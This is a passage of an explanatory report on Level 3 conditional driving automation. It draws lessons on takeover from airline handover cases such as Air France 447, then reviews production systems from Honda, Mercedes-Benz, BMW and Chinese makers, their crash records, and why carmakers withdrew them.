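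Earlier research that Kröger and Brettin cite judges a stopping place by how often cars end up there, how risky it is and how quickly somebody resolves the situation. How long a car stays there can matter as much as where it stops. If a minute in a motorway lane were 30 times as dangerous as a minute on the shoulder, two minutes in the lane would carry the same risk as an hour on the shoulder. Stopping in lane may therefore be less harmful than it sounds if the driver of a Level 3 car wakes up during the braking and moves off at once, but if the driver has had a stroke, the car will stay there until help comes.

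A driver who does wake up is stopped in a lane of moving traffic, with the hazard lights flashing and the automation locked out. They have to work out what is happening on the road and accelerate into traffic, which is harder than the task they missed. Kröger and Brettin found that regulations and standards contain very little about how to exit a minimal risk condition. The European Union, for instance, leaves the instructions for fully automated vehicles to the manufacturer's operating manual.

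The new global rules for automated driving also leave room for in-lane stops. According to proposed guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules set out when a car must reach its safe end state, but not how it gets there or exactly what that state is. The expected end state is a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights, and the guidance gives stopping in lane as one example.

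Kröger and Brettin suggest a stricter principle: if a car's automatic stop would leave it somewhere unacceptable, the car should perhaps not drive itself there, even if it can handle the road. For Level 3, this would limit the operational design domain to places where the car can both drive and stop acceptably. A system that can't change lanes might have to stay out of jams that are likely to clear quickly, and one that drives at higher speeds might have to hand over before a long tunnel or bridge with no shoulder. Buyers would get fewer kilometres of automated driving, but the car would depend less on the driver waking up.

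## What do airline cockpits show about handing back control?

Airline pilots have been taking control back from automation for decades, and both sides of the argument about Level 3 can find support in their record. Critics can cite crashes that followed a handover, such as the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, which Inagaki uses to show that a handover started by the machine does not always succeed. Defenders can cite aviation's overall safety. Boeing figures in Inagaki's slides put hull losses, meaning aircraft damaged beyond repair, at more than 40 per million departures in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Over that period, automation took over nearly all the flying. A long-haul pilot now flies by hand for about three of the 800 to 900 hours they spend in the air each year.

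Automation can't account for all of the improvement in airline safety since the 1950s, because engines, weather radar and air traffic control also improved. Neither a low accident rate nor a single crash is enough to show how often crews fail to cope with the rare handovers that go wrong.

### Air France 447

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Less than four hours later it was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet (10.7 km) over the Atlantic, at night and in cloud. The captain had just left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

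The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, wrote in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes outside an aircraft that measure its airspeed. The speed readings began to disagree, and the autopilot disconnected.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | One co-pilot takes the controls and soon raises the nose |
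| 11 s | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The A330's computers normally prevent a stall, but they had switched to a mode without this protection because the airspeed readings were inconsistent. The co-pilot who was flying kept raising the nose, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed as it gained height. It peaked at about 38,000 feet, then fell at around 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up, and everyone on board died.

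The fault was not very dangerous at first. BEA simulated the first 49 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and found that, if the pilot had not touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but kept roughly the same height. The investigators attributed the pilot's first sharp pull on the controls to surprise, made worse by earlier worry about the weather and a lack of practice at hand-flying at high altitude. They offered several possible explanations for why the pilot kept pulling, but did not choose between them.

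The crew got little help in working out what was wrong. No message clearly identified the disagreement between the speed readings, though several listed its consequences. One alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that shows a pilot where to steer, disappeared and came back several times, and at the critical moment the bars indicated nose up. BEA thinks the pilot may have followed them.

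The stall warning, which neither co-pilot ever mentioned, was also misleading. It relied on sensor readings that the system discarded below 60 knots, so it stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

The ice affected the autopilot and the pilots at the same time, depriving the autopilot of the data it needed and the pilots of reliable airspeed readings for up to a minute. This may be the most useful detail for critics of Level 3, because a driver who takes over from a car in sudden heavy rain has the same problem. BEA also questioned the reasoning behind the handover. Designers had assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. This crew never steadied the aircraft, so they never diagnosed the fault and the procedure did not help them.

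### Crews that took over successfully

Three weeks later the same kind of fault occurred on another A330, Northwest Airlines flight 8 from Hong Kong to Tokyo, with 217 people on board. The plane was at 39,000 feet in daylight when it flew into cloud with hail and a short burst of intense rain. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Factual Report* gives an account that begins much like BEA's. The speed readings fluctuated, the autopilot disconnected, the computers dropped some of their protections and a stall warning sounded briefly.

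This crew reported that, following their checklist, they held the aircraft's pitch and engine power at reference values and waited for the airspeed readings to return. The aircraft stayed within 150 feet of its assigned altitude, and after about 35 seconds they could switch the autopilot back on. Just over a minute later the readings failed again, for longer. The aircraft climbed about 250 feet and came back down. The crew flew on to Tokyo and landed with nobody hurt.

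The two crews faced slightly different situations. Northwest's aircraft had an optional software feature that displays a specific caution when the speed readings differ by more than 16 knots, so its pilots had a message pointing to the fault. They could also see better, and because the Air France crash had happened only three weeks earlier, they may well have had that kind of failure in mind. No one can say how much each of these helped.

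Training alone doesn't explain the difference. Both Air France co-pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but at low altitude and without the many messages they received over the Atlantic. Australian investigators describe a Jetstar flight in October 2009 on which the same failure did not affect the flight path and the crew followed the documented procedures (ATSB, 2011). Most of the airline's A330 pilots had not been trained for that failure at the time.

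BEA also examined 13 earlier cases on A330s and the closely related A340. The autopilot disconnected in every one, and every aircraft stayed within the range of speeds and heights at which it could fly safely. Yet the investigators found no sign that any crew had applied the official procedure, and four crews had not recognised the problem. Most crews seem to have succeeded by flying steadily until the readings came back, which worked because the situation called for almost no action.

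These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate. BEA chose the ones for which it had enough data, and airlines don't normally have to report such events to the NTSB. Northwest found ten similar events in its own recordings from the previous two years. A crash gets a three-year investigation, but a crew that holds altitude for a minute and continues the flight may leave no public record, so anyone who judges handovers by the famous cases will overestimate their danger.

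### Aircraft that act without the pilot

Aviation is known for leaving the final decision to the pilot, but designers have made exceptions where people would be too slow or might not respond. Inagaki, whose calculations with Sheridan favoured a car that keeps control until its driver acts, ranks such systems on a ten-step scale that is separate from SAE International's. A person decides what happens on the first five steps, and from the sixth upwards the machine can act without anyone's consent.

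Collision avoidance in airliners has become more automated. In the original version, the system detects another aircraft on a collision course and tells the pilot to climb or descend. The pilot has to disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand, but may refuse for a good reason. Pilots rarely use this technique, so it puts a heavy burden on them when a collision threatens. In a later design, the pilot only has to approve the manoeuvre with a button, and the system flies it. The most automated version sends the instruction straight to the autopilot, which avoids the other aircraft without any action from the crew.

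A sudden loss of cabin pressure calls for a different design, because pilots short of oxygen may be unable to respond. On some aircraft, the system warns the crew and begins a countdown. If they neither cancel it nor take the controls, the aircraft moves sideways off its route and descends quickly towards thicker air. This is the closest cockpit equivalent to the automatic stop in UN Regulation 157, since both systems act when the human does not respond.

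Automatic compensation for uneven engine thrust starts without a countdown. If one engine of a twin-engined aircraft loses power during the take-off run, the other pushes the nose to one side and the aircraft may leave the runway. The system compares the engines continually and moves the rudder as soon as it finds a large enough difference. It also moves the rudder pedals, so the pilots can feel what it is doing. Similarly, a Level 3 car brakes by itself when a van cuts in because there is no time to ask the driver to take over.

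These systems show that handovers can sometimes be avoided, contrary to what some critics assume. Where a person could not respond in time, aircraft designers sometimes removed the handover, and carmakers can do the same. But choosing an action for the machine is easier when one action is nearly always right. An aircraft that has lost cabin pressure needs to descend, provided there is no high ground below, whereas the best action for a car whose driver has not responded depends on the traffic.

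### How a car differs from a cockpit

*The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (Casner, Hutchins and Norman, 2016) applied aviation's experience to cars and warned that partial automation gives drivers a false sense of security. In a web post about the article, Norman (2016) explains that the most obvious difference between flying and driving is the time available to respond. Pilots can take minutes to understand a problem, and they usually have those minutes because an aircraft in cruise is about ten kilometres up, whereas drivers may have only a fraction of a second.

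Air France 447 suggests that this comparison overstates the pilots' advantage. The crew had more than four minutes before they hit the sea, but only 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and recovery became harder with every second after that. Norman's figure of a fraction of a second applies to a Level 2 driver whose car makes a mistake, or a Level 3 user whose car misses a hazard. Someone who gets a normal takeover request has ten seconds, the minimum Norman thinks a driver needs to notice a problem and work out what is happening.

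Aircraft have a clearer advantage in their distance from obstacles. The Northwest crew drifted 250 feet from their assigned height without harm, but a car that drifts two metres sideways may hit something. BEA's simulated aircraft flew on for most of a minute with nobody correcting it, whereas a car without a driver or an active system would probably leave its lane at the first bend. But a car can stop, and its driver can usually see the problem through the windscreen. The Air France pilots were in cloud at night and had to judge their situation from instruments that disagreed.

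Pilots also have far more training than drivers. The three on flight 447 had more than 20,000 flying hours between them, and the airline regularly tested them in simulators and on ordinary flights. A driver can buy a Level 3 car without passing any test on how to take over from it. *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) calls for work towards minimum training standards for people who drive partially automated cars. Training would help with simple misunderstandings, such as whether the driver may sleep, but the Air France case gives less reason to hope that a short course would prepare somebody for a confusing emergency.

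Drivers' only advantage over pilots may be that they keep up their skills. The owner of a traffic-jam system still does most of the driving, whereas a pilot who flies manually for three hours a year seems to lack practice in the way that worried Bainbridge.

A second pilot is supposed to catch the first one's mistakes. On flight 447 the other co-pilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent, but soon went back to trying to identify the fault. Later this co-pilot took over the controls and the first took them back, neither announcing it. None of the three pilots recognised the stall. Two people who see the same misleading displays and hear the same alarms are not independent checks on each other. A lone driver lacks even this imperfect check and has to rely on the car to detect a bad or missing takeover.

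The most important difference between pilots and Level 3 users for this argument is the duty to monitor. A pilot on autopilot must keep checking that the system is flying properly and step in when it isn't, which is much closer to a Level 2 driver's job than to that of a Level 3 fallback-ready user, who may read. Evidence that pilots monitor their instruments poorly or trust the autopilot too much therefore bears mainly on Level 2. Inagaki quotes an exchange, which he dates to a 1995 publication by the US aviation regulator, in which a pilot cannot explain what the autopilot is doing but assumes it has its reasons. A Level 3 user is allowed to trust the system in this way until the takeover alert sounds.

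The A330's autopilot also disconnected without notice, and the pilots had to fly at once, whereas a Level 3 driver ordinarily gets ten seconds to take over. Even the design that Inagaki and Sheridan rejected waits before switching off.

Finally, drivers would take over much more often. A pilot might go a whole career without losing all the airspeed readings. A commuter who uses a traffic-jam system twice on each of 220 working days would go through 440 handovers a year, nearly all of them easy. That is good practice for easy handovers, but it may also teach the commuter to expect only easy ones. Frequent handovers also raise the standard the system has to meet. With a million such owners, even if only one handover in a million went badly, there would be 440 bad handovers a year.

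### Which lessons carry over

Critics can fairly argue that if trained pilots who were awake and on duty could lose control after a handover, a driver who has been reading could too. The comparison is strongest when the handover is sudden and hard to interpret and the same cause disables both the automation and the person. It is weak for a handover at the end of a traffic jam, where the driver has nothing to diagnose. The comparison shows only that such failures can happen, since nobody knows how often crews fail in similar circumstances.

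Aviation's accident record is poor evidence in defence of conditional automation, because it comes from trained crews who work in pairs and have to monitor the automation. The 13 crews in BEA's study provide better evidence. They kept their aircraft safe without fully understanding the fault, because they only had to hold steady. A car could make a driver's task similarly simple by handing over where staying in lane at the same speed will be safe for the next 15 seconds or so. The Gothenburg drivers took about that long to start watching the road normally again. The task would not be as simple if the car handed over just before a merge or a lane closure.

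Carmakers can also learn from cockpit alarms. A takeover request that states its cause, as the caution on the Northwest aircraft did, leaves the driver with less to work out, and a car should not keep showing steering guidance based on sensors it has judged unreliable. These lessons carry over fairly well because they don't depend on a pilot's skill, and if anything, a driver with ten seconds and no co-pilot needs a clear message more than a pilot does.

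The case for letting the machine act when nobody responds also applies to cars, since drivers usually have less time to respond than pilots do. But the result may be less safe in a car. A crew that wakes at a lower altitude after an automatic descent can breathe again, while a driver who wakes in a car stopped on a motorway may be in more danger than when it was moving.

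## How have the Level 3 cars on sale worked, and how safe have they been?

Carmakers have sold Level 3 cars since 2021, so there is now a little direct evidence to add to the evidence from simulators, test tracks and cockpits. Most of these cars drive themselves only in slow motorway traffic, and no public crash report seems to involve a failed takeover in one. But the fleets are small, and outside China there seem to be no public figures for how far the cars have travelled with the system on.

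### Three systems built for traffic jams

Honda launched the first Level 3 system on sale, Traffic Jam Pilot, in Japan in 2021 on its Legend saloon. Hua and colleagues report that it works on divided highways, often starting once traffic has slowed to less than 30 km/h, and keeps driving until the car exceeds about 50 km/h. It may then ask the driver to take over, a handover almost exactly like the commuter's. Lights on the steering wheel, navigation screen and glovebox show that the system is driving, and they turn orange and blink when the driver must take over. Honda has not disclosed how long the driver gets to respond, but Hua and colleagues estimate 5 to 10 seconds.

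Mercedes-Benz followed with Drive Pilot, which in December 2021 became the first Level 3 system approved under UN Regulation 157, according to the company (Mercedes-Benz, 2021). It went on sale in Germany the following year in the S-Class and the electric EQS. The version that Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues tested for *Acceptance and Trust* (2023) drove at up to 60 km/h on German motorways. It needed good conditions and another vehicle in front, and did not work in roadworks.

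A detailed digital map determines where the driver can switch Drive Pilot on, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT*, a safety document published in February 2019, before the launch. The car checks its position on the map in two independent ways, by using corrected satellite signals and by comparing the signs, poles and guardrails around it with those on the map. Other sensors measure how wet the road is and detect sirens.

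In 2025 Mercedes raised the system's top speed in Germany to 95 km/h. The company says this version works in flowing traffic on all 13,191 km of autobahn "under certain conditions", and charges at least 5,950 euros for it. The system is available in the United States only in California and Nevada, where the limit stayed at 60 km/h pending approval, the company told Carscoops. The higher limit weakens one of the defenders' better arguments, that a car stopping in a jam is among other slow vehicles.

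BMW has offered Personal Pilot L3 in some 7 Series cars in Germany since March 2024. BMW was the first carmaker to gain approval for a Level 3 system and a Level 2 system in the same car. The Level 2 system, Highway Assistant, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. A driver could therefore read in a traffic jam in Level 3 and, ten minutes later, have to watch the road in Level 2, with hands off the wheel both times.

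| | Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sold | Japan, 2021 | Germany, 2022 | Germany, 2024 |
| Roads | Divided highways | Mapped, divided motorways | Mapped, divided motorways |
| Top speed | 50 km/h | 60 km/h; 95 km/h in Germany since 2025 | 60 km/h |
| Time budget | Undisclosed, perhaps 5–10 s | 10 s | Probably 10 s |
| Driver monitoring | Camera: face, eyes, movement | Camera: head and both eyes | Camera and sensors: alertness, seating position, belt |
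| If nobody responds | Stops, moving to the outer lane or shoulder if it can | Stops in lane and calls for help | Stops in lane |

Honda's system is the slowest of the three but has the most capable automatic stop, because it can change lanes to get out of the way. Hua and colleagues found that the other two could not pull over to the shoulder, but their paper describes the 60 km/h version of Drive Pilot. The 95 km/h version may do better, because UN Regulation 157 sets stricter requirements for the automatic stop above 60 km/h.

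### From the first signal to the emergency call

Mercedes-Benz designed Drive Pilot to hand control back to the driver when an emergency vehicle approaches. A commuter answering emails on the car's central screen in a traffic jam would therefore have to take over if an ambulance came up from behind with its siren on.

The car's microphones and cameras detect the ambulance, and the system issues a takeover request. A status display pulses red, and the central screen interrupts the emails to show a warning, accompanied by a sound or vibration. In the production car, according to Hua and colleagues, red lights also come on in the steering wheel and the seat belt tightens. Mercedes also planned for the car to give the reason for its request, on the display or aloud if the driver asks, whereas the Air France pilots had no such message when their autopilot disconnected.

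The commuter has ten seconds to take over by steering, braking, accelerating or pressing a button on the wheel. In the meantime, the system keeps driving and will brake or steer to avoid a crash if another car cuts in. It ignores accidental knocks, so a knee against the wheel should not switch it off.

If the commuter does nothing, the car begins to brake. Once it has slowed enough, it turns on the hazard lamps and repeats the request to drive, with a message that it is stopping. Once stopped, it secures itself against rolling away. If the commuter still doesn't respond, it makes an emergency call to Mercedes's response centre and unlocks the doors so that rescuers can get in.

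Mercedes wrote that Drive Pilot would not rely on its user in an urgent and hazardous situation, which is the design Inagaki and Sheridan favoured. Mercedes duplicated critical parts, including those for steering, braking and power, so that the system could still handle such situations without the user after a fault. The company also admitted that the system cannot avoid every crash, such as when a deer runs out immediately in front of the car or another driver cuts in too late for anyone to react.

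A traffic jam is one of the safer places on a motorway to stop in lane. But if an ambulance triggers a takeover request and the driver does not respond, the stopped car could block the ambulance.

### Two pilot fleets in China

China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. Both can drive themselves only in a single lane on certain expressways, according to *首批L3级自动驾驶“证”规军，深蓝SL03汽车“小蓝灯”持证上岗* (2026), a report from the technology site IT Home (IT之家). Changan's Deepal SL03 can do so in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h in congestion, and BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S can do so in Beijing at up to 80 km/h.

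Neither has been a normal consumer product. Changan told investors in July 2026 that a fleet operator, Chongqing Changan Chelian Technology, was running its cars and that sales to private customers would follow, according to 格隆汇's *长安汽车(000625.SZ)：长安L3级自动驾驶系统已在复杂且魔幻的8D重庆真实道路测试* (2026). The Arcfox pilot began in January with 30 cars. An industry ministry official said in 经济参考报's *L3准入试点扩容 多要素推动自动驾驶商业化落地* (2026) that a second round of approvals was under way in October. Deepal's chairman, Deng Chenghao, complained the same month that other companies had been exaggerating when they advertised "Level 3" cars.

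The Chinese handover resembles the European one. China Economic Times reporters 李 and 刘 (2026) write in *L3落地提速 高阶智驾迎来商业化实测攻坚* that the Deepal alerts its driver with text, a voice message and a tightening seat belt, and stops the car if the driver does not take over within ten seconds. If an Arcfox driver does not respond, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows down towards the side of the road while staff try to contact the driver. A compulsory Chinese standard, due to apply from July 2027, sets the same basic handover times as UN Regulation 157.

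Li Shengbo of Tsinghua University told the reporters that a system cannot always judge where it can drive safely, which makes it hard to guarantee a warning early enough for the driver to start paying attention again. Yue Lishengsa of Tongji University was more worried about drivers who take over before they understand the situation. Yue thinks carmakers have concentrated on drivers who respond too late because lost awareness is much harder to assess. The drivers in the Gothenburg road study had the problem Yue describes.

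### Thirty first-time users

Schwindt-Drews and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt bought an EQS and used it to study how ordinary drivers react to Drive Pilot. They recruited 30 people aged 21 to 69 who had never driven a Level 3 car. Participants watched a two-minute video about the system, then drove on a four-kilometre stretch of the A60 motorway during the morning or late-afternoon rush. Most earlier experiments had used simulators or a hidden human driver, but this car drove itself in public traffic.

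The participants each switched the system on slightly more than five times, for an average of 3.2 minutes at a time. The study therefore produced about eight hours of Level 3 driving. At 60 km/h or less, the car can't have covered much more than 500 km in that time.

Average trust rose from 4.84 before the drive to 6.12 afterwards on a 7-point scale, and a separate score for mistrust fell from 2.55 to 2.03. Everyone reported feeling safe, although ten needed a little time first. Perceived safety rose only from 4.43 to 4.70, which could have been due to chance.

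Nine participants felt unable to stop monitoring the car, and four said using the system was as tiring as driving. Like the Dutch assessors, these participants got little of the benefit that Level 3 buyers pay for. They expected to relax with more practice, which would make the system more useful but might also make them slower to take over.

Some participants did not understand why the system had switched itself off or would not switch on again. People who saw the message "Road section unsuitable", for example, could not tell what was wrong with the road. Mercedes had set out to explain such things to the driver, but in these cases the explanation was too vague to help. Participants' trust in the system still rose, so people may come to trust a system whose limits they don't understand.

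Schwindt-Drews and colleagues recorded what people thought of the car, but did not report how quickly they took over or how well they drove afterwards. They left methods for assessing drivers' readiness to future research. Each person took part only once, so the results don't show what happens after months of ownership. Most participants were comfortable with technology, and the researchers warn that older people may use the system differently.

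Higher trust isn't evidence of safety. It is useful if it leads people to use a system that drives better than they do, but harmful if it leads them to sleep while the system is driving.

### Misuse, and what the cameras can catch

Some of the Darmstadt drivers misused the car even with a researcher filming them. Two tried to change their seating position while Drive Pilot was on, which could have slowed or prevented a takeover. Others let go of the steering wheel later, when only the car's Level 2 system was running, and the car had to warn them to hold it. The researchers could not tell whether these drivers overestimated the Level 2 system or had forgotten which system was on. Mercedes uses turquoise lights for Level 3 and green for Level 2 to prevent drivers from confusing the two, but the colours may not have worked for everyone.

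This kind of misuse is easy to overlook because it happens after the Level 3 system has worked properly and switched off. A driver gets used to looking away in a traffic jam and keeps doing it on the next stretch of road, where only the driver is responsible for watching. The UN bans cars from switching straight from Level 3 to Level 2, but the driver can still turn on Level 2 a moment later.

Falling asleep is the more obvious danger. Hua and colleagues cite a study that found a 3.38% rate of sleeping during Level 3 driving, but they don't say whether this is a share of people, trips or time. If it were a share of trips, a commuter who used the system on 440 trips a year would fall asleep on about 15 of them.

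Some people misuse these systems because they wrongly believe they may sleep or leave the seat, while others know the rules and break them. Hua and colleagues borrow a classification from medical devices that distinguishes between mistakes caused by a poor display, deliberate misuse, and use outside the intended conditions. Drive Pilot's map largely prevents use on the wrong roads, because the system won't switch on there. A clearer display should reduce mistakes. Carmakers depend mostly on driver monitoring to limit deliberate misuse.

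Honda's camera checks which way the driver is facing, whether their eyes are open and whether they are moving. BMW combines a camera with sensors in the steering wheel and pedals, and also checks the seat belt. Mercedes's system is designed to warn a driver who falls asleep or leaves the seat, issue a takeover request if they ignore the warning, and finally stop the car automatically. Monitoring can limit how long the car drives with nobody available to take over, provided the camera recognises what has happened, but it can't keep the driver awake.

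A drunk driver is harder to detect. None of these descriptions mentions an alcohol test, and a drunk driver who sits upright with open eyes would probably pass the checks.

Little is known about how well the monitoring works in customers' cars. An assessment would need to measure how many sleeping drivers the cameras miss and how often they raise false alarms, since drivers who get many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings. Hua and colleagues report that nobody has comprehensively evaluated the usability and effectiveness of the production systems, and they doubt that technical measures alone will prevent misuse.

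### The crash record

Hua and colleagues found no crash involving a Level 3 system such as Drive Pilot or Personal Pilot in US federal data up to 13 June 2025. They also wrote that little is known about how safe these systems are in real use. BMW sold Personal Pilot only in Germany, so its lack of US crashes is not evidence that it is safe, and the finding effectively covers only Drive Pilot in two states.

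Very few cars in those states had Drive Pilot, so few could have crashed. Mercedes-Benz USA's *DRIVE PILOT Software Update* (2025) told dealers to update 114 S-Class and EQS cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years so that the system would work in more situations, including some construction zones. That number gives a rough idea of the fleet's size, though it may include unsold cars and leave out cars that did not need the update.

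If all 114 cars had driven 20 km in Level 3 on each of 220 working days, a generous assumption for a system that works only in heavy traffic, they would have covered about 500,000 km in a year, which is less than many people drive in a lifetime without a serious crash.

The federal reporting rules are reasonably well suited to capturing crashes that follow a handover. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires companies under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* to report sufficiently serious crashes if a Level 3, 4 or 5 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. A driver who takes over and crashes 20 seconds later should appear in the data. But Hua and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain fully stable control, so the rule could miss a few later crashes that result from a handover.

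The data have other problems. Companies have sometimes reported Level 2 systems as more highly automated ones, and vice versa. They also don't have to tell NHTSA how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Since 16 June 2025, three days after Hua and colleagues' cut-off, a minor crash has counted only if the damage exceeded a threshold, which makes later totals hard to compare with earlier ones.

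More recent federal work adds little about Level 3. A presentation by NHTSA analyst Espeland (2026), *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, examines crashes in which an automated driving system had been on during the previous 30 seconds, but only for Levels 4 and 5.

There may have been at least one Drive Pilot crash in California. On the Tesla Motors Club forum, a user called Daniel in SD posted what appears to be the text of a Mercedes collision report. It describes a test car doing 15 to 20 mph in stop-and-go traffic with Level 3 on. A truck in the next lane seemed to be moving into the car's path, so the system braked to a stop, and another truck hit the Mercedes from behind. Nobody was hurt.

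A forum post is weak evidence, and Hua and colleagues may have counted only customers' cars. But if the account is accurate, it shows that a Level 3 car can be in a crash without any handover. The account has too little detail to tell whether the system braked unnecessarily or avoided a worse collision.

Data from Germany and Japan would be more informative, because Germany has had two of the three systems and Japan has had Honda's since 2021. Neither country seems to have a public count of Level 3 crashes, cars sold or kilometres driven. That doesn't mean there have been no crashes. Data may accumulate slowly, since carmakers have withdrawn some of these systems.

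The distances published for Level 3 cars in China come from the manufacturers. Deepal reported 125,600 km on its approved roads by 30 June 2026, with no traffic violations and no risk of collision, according to 李 and 刘. Arcfox reported more than 110,000 km with no accidents by the end of August, and Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that Arcfox's total was over 150,000 km by 16 October. Both companies' totals may include kilometres driven with Level 3 off.

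Safety results also depend on which crashes a company counts. Deepal counts those in which its car was at least half to blame, so a crash like the one in California, in which a truck hit the Mercedes from behind, might not be included.

Even if there were no crashes of any kind, about 236,000 km is a short distance for judging safety. If these cars crashed once every 80,000 km on average, they would still have a 5% chance of covering 236,000 km without a crash. The Chinese results therefore suggest that very frequent crashes are unlikely, at least for fleets on selected roads. Private owners may behave differently from fleet drivers, especially after many uneventful trips.

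## Why have carmakers launched, delayed and withdrawn Level 3?

In early 2026 Mercedes-Benz and BMW both decided to leave Level 3 out of the revised versions of their flagship saloons. Both companies blamed weak demand, and neither has ruled out bringing it back. A critic could still see the decisions as a tacit admission that the design doesn't work. The companies' explanations call for some caution, because a carmaker that has sold a feature has little to gain from calling it dangerous.

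| Date | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Audi | Announces a Level 3 system for the A8 |
| May 2020 | Audi | Confirms that this generation of the A8 will not get it |
| 2021 | Honda | Launches Traffic Jam Pilot in Japan |
| June 2021 | BMW | Postpones Level 3 in the iX, citing safety |
| 2022 | Mercedes-Benz | Launches Drive Pilot in Germany |
| March 2024 | BMW | Launches Personal Pilot L3 in Germany |
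| August 2025 | Stellantis | Confirms that it has not launched its Level 3 system |
| December 2025 | Changan, BAIC | Win China's first Level 3 approvals |
| January 2026 | Mercedes-Benz | Leaves Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class |
| February 2026 | BMW | Drops Personal Pilot L3 from the revised 7 Series |
| Late 2027 (planned) | Volkswagen | Level 3 in customers' cars in China |
| 2028 (planned) | General Motors, Ford | Eyes-off motorway driving in the United States |

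### The Audi that never drove itself

Audi presented the traffic jam pilot in its new A8 as the world's first Level 3 system. It would have worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways with separated carriageways, much like the systems that Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold later. Germany had passed a law in 2017 that let drivers hand control to such a system. But no customer used it, and in May 2020 Audi confirmed that the then-current A8 would not get it.

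Audi said that no country had a way to approve its Level 3 system in a production car, according to Autovista Group's *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy* (2020). It also mentioned the cost of development and the demand it expected in each market. The A8 was already well into its life as a model, so Audi had few years left to sell the system. Audi also cited an "attitude of responsibility", a vague phrase that could refer to safety, the law or both.

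The legal explanation is convincing for 2020, since UN Regulation 157 took effect only in January 2021. But it doesn't explain why Audi still wasn't among the three companies that had brought Level 3 to market by August 2025. Cost and demand probably mattered more once the regulation was in force.

Motor Authority, citing Automotive News Europe, reported that company lawyers had warned Audi's executives about misuse and said Audi would be liable if a car crashed with the system on. This account is second-hand, but it is the closest the Audi case comes to the critics' argument, because a person who misuses a Level 3 system may not take over.

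Still, a company can fear liability without thinking that its system is dangerous. Suppose drivers would have ten crashes on a stretch of motorway and a Level 3 system would have five. The system is safer, but a manufacturer that would have paid for none of the ten may have to pay for all five. Hetzner (2021), in *Tired of traffic jams?*, reports that executives worried about this shift in liability and preferred to improve systems that leave the legal risk with the driver.

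### Why Mercedes-Benz dropped Drive Pilot

Mercedes describes its January 2026 decision as a pause. *Mercedes temporarily scraps its Level 3 ‘eyes-off’ driving feature* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the company cited middling demand and high production costs. Its spokesman, Tobias Mueller, said the company did not want to offer a system with little benefit to customers when a better one was two or three years away.

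The operating conditions explain much of the weak demand. Besides a mapped motorway and a vehicle ahead, Drive Pilot needed dry weather, daylight and readable lane markings. An owner who commuted before dawn in winter could go for weeks without using it.

American customers also had to order the right hardware and then pay $2,500 a year, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. The cars went on sale in the United States in December 2023, and by the following April California's motor vehicle department had recorded one sale (Fortune, 2024). Sales must have grown after that, but the fleet was still tiny, with 114 cars in the 2025 software update.

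In Germany too, few customers would pay several thousand euros extra for what the system could do, according to heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*. The article lists the duty to take over within seconds as a drawback, along with the speed limit and the many restrictions. If buyers also saw that duty as a drawback, it reduced demand even if it caused no crashes.

Mercedes also had trouble with a supplier. Mueller said the car needed lidar to make up for the weaknesses of cameras, such as sensitivity to sun glare. Mercedes ended its contract with the lidar maker Luminar in 2024 because Luminar failed to meet the requirements, and Luminar later filed for bankruptcy. But Drive Pilot stayed on sale for at least a year after the contract ended, so the supplier problem was probably not the main reason for the decision.

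The company told WardsAuto that certifying Level 3 state by state was a further obstacle in the United States. It is now working on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h) instead of 95 km/h, so it probably thinks handovers are manageable. But planning a system commits the company to little, and heise thinks Level 3 will almost certainly not return in this generation of the S-Class.

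### BMW, Stellantis and Honda

BMW is the one company in this history that clearly blamed safety for a delay. It had promised Level 3 for the iX, an electric SUV due in late 2021, but in June of that year it postponed the feature indefinitely, citing safety concerns that Hetzner doesn't specify. BMW launched Personal Pilot L3 less than three years later, so it must have decided that those concerns could be resolved, at least in a traffic jam at 60 km/h.

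heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand as its reasons for dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series. According to S&P Global (2026), BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable but that BMW would pursue it if a viable business model emerged.

BMW's Level 3 system had to compete with a Level 2 system that covers normal motorway speeds for about a quarter of the price. Personal Pilot L3 cost €6,000 and worked at up to 60 km/h. In the iX3, a €1,450 package includes a hands-free Level 2 system that works at up to 130 km/h, although the driver has to watch the road. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) adds that BMW can offer the Level 2 system in 60 countries.

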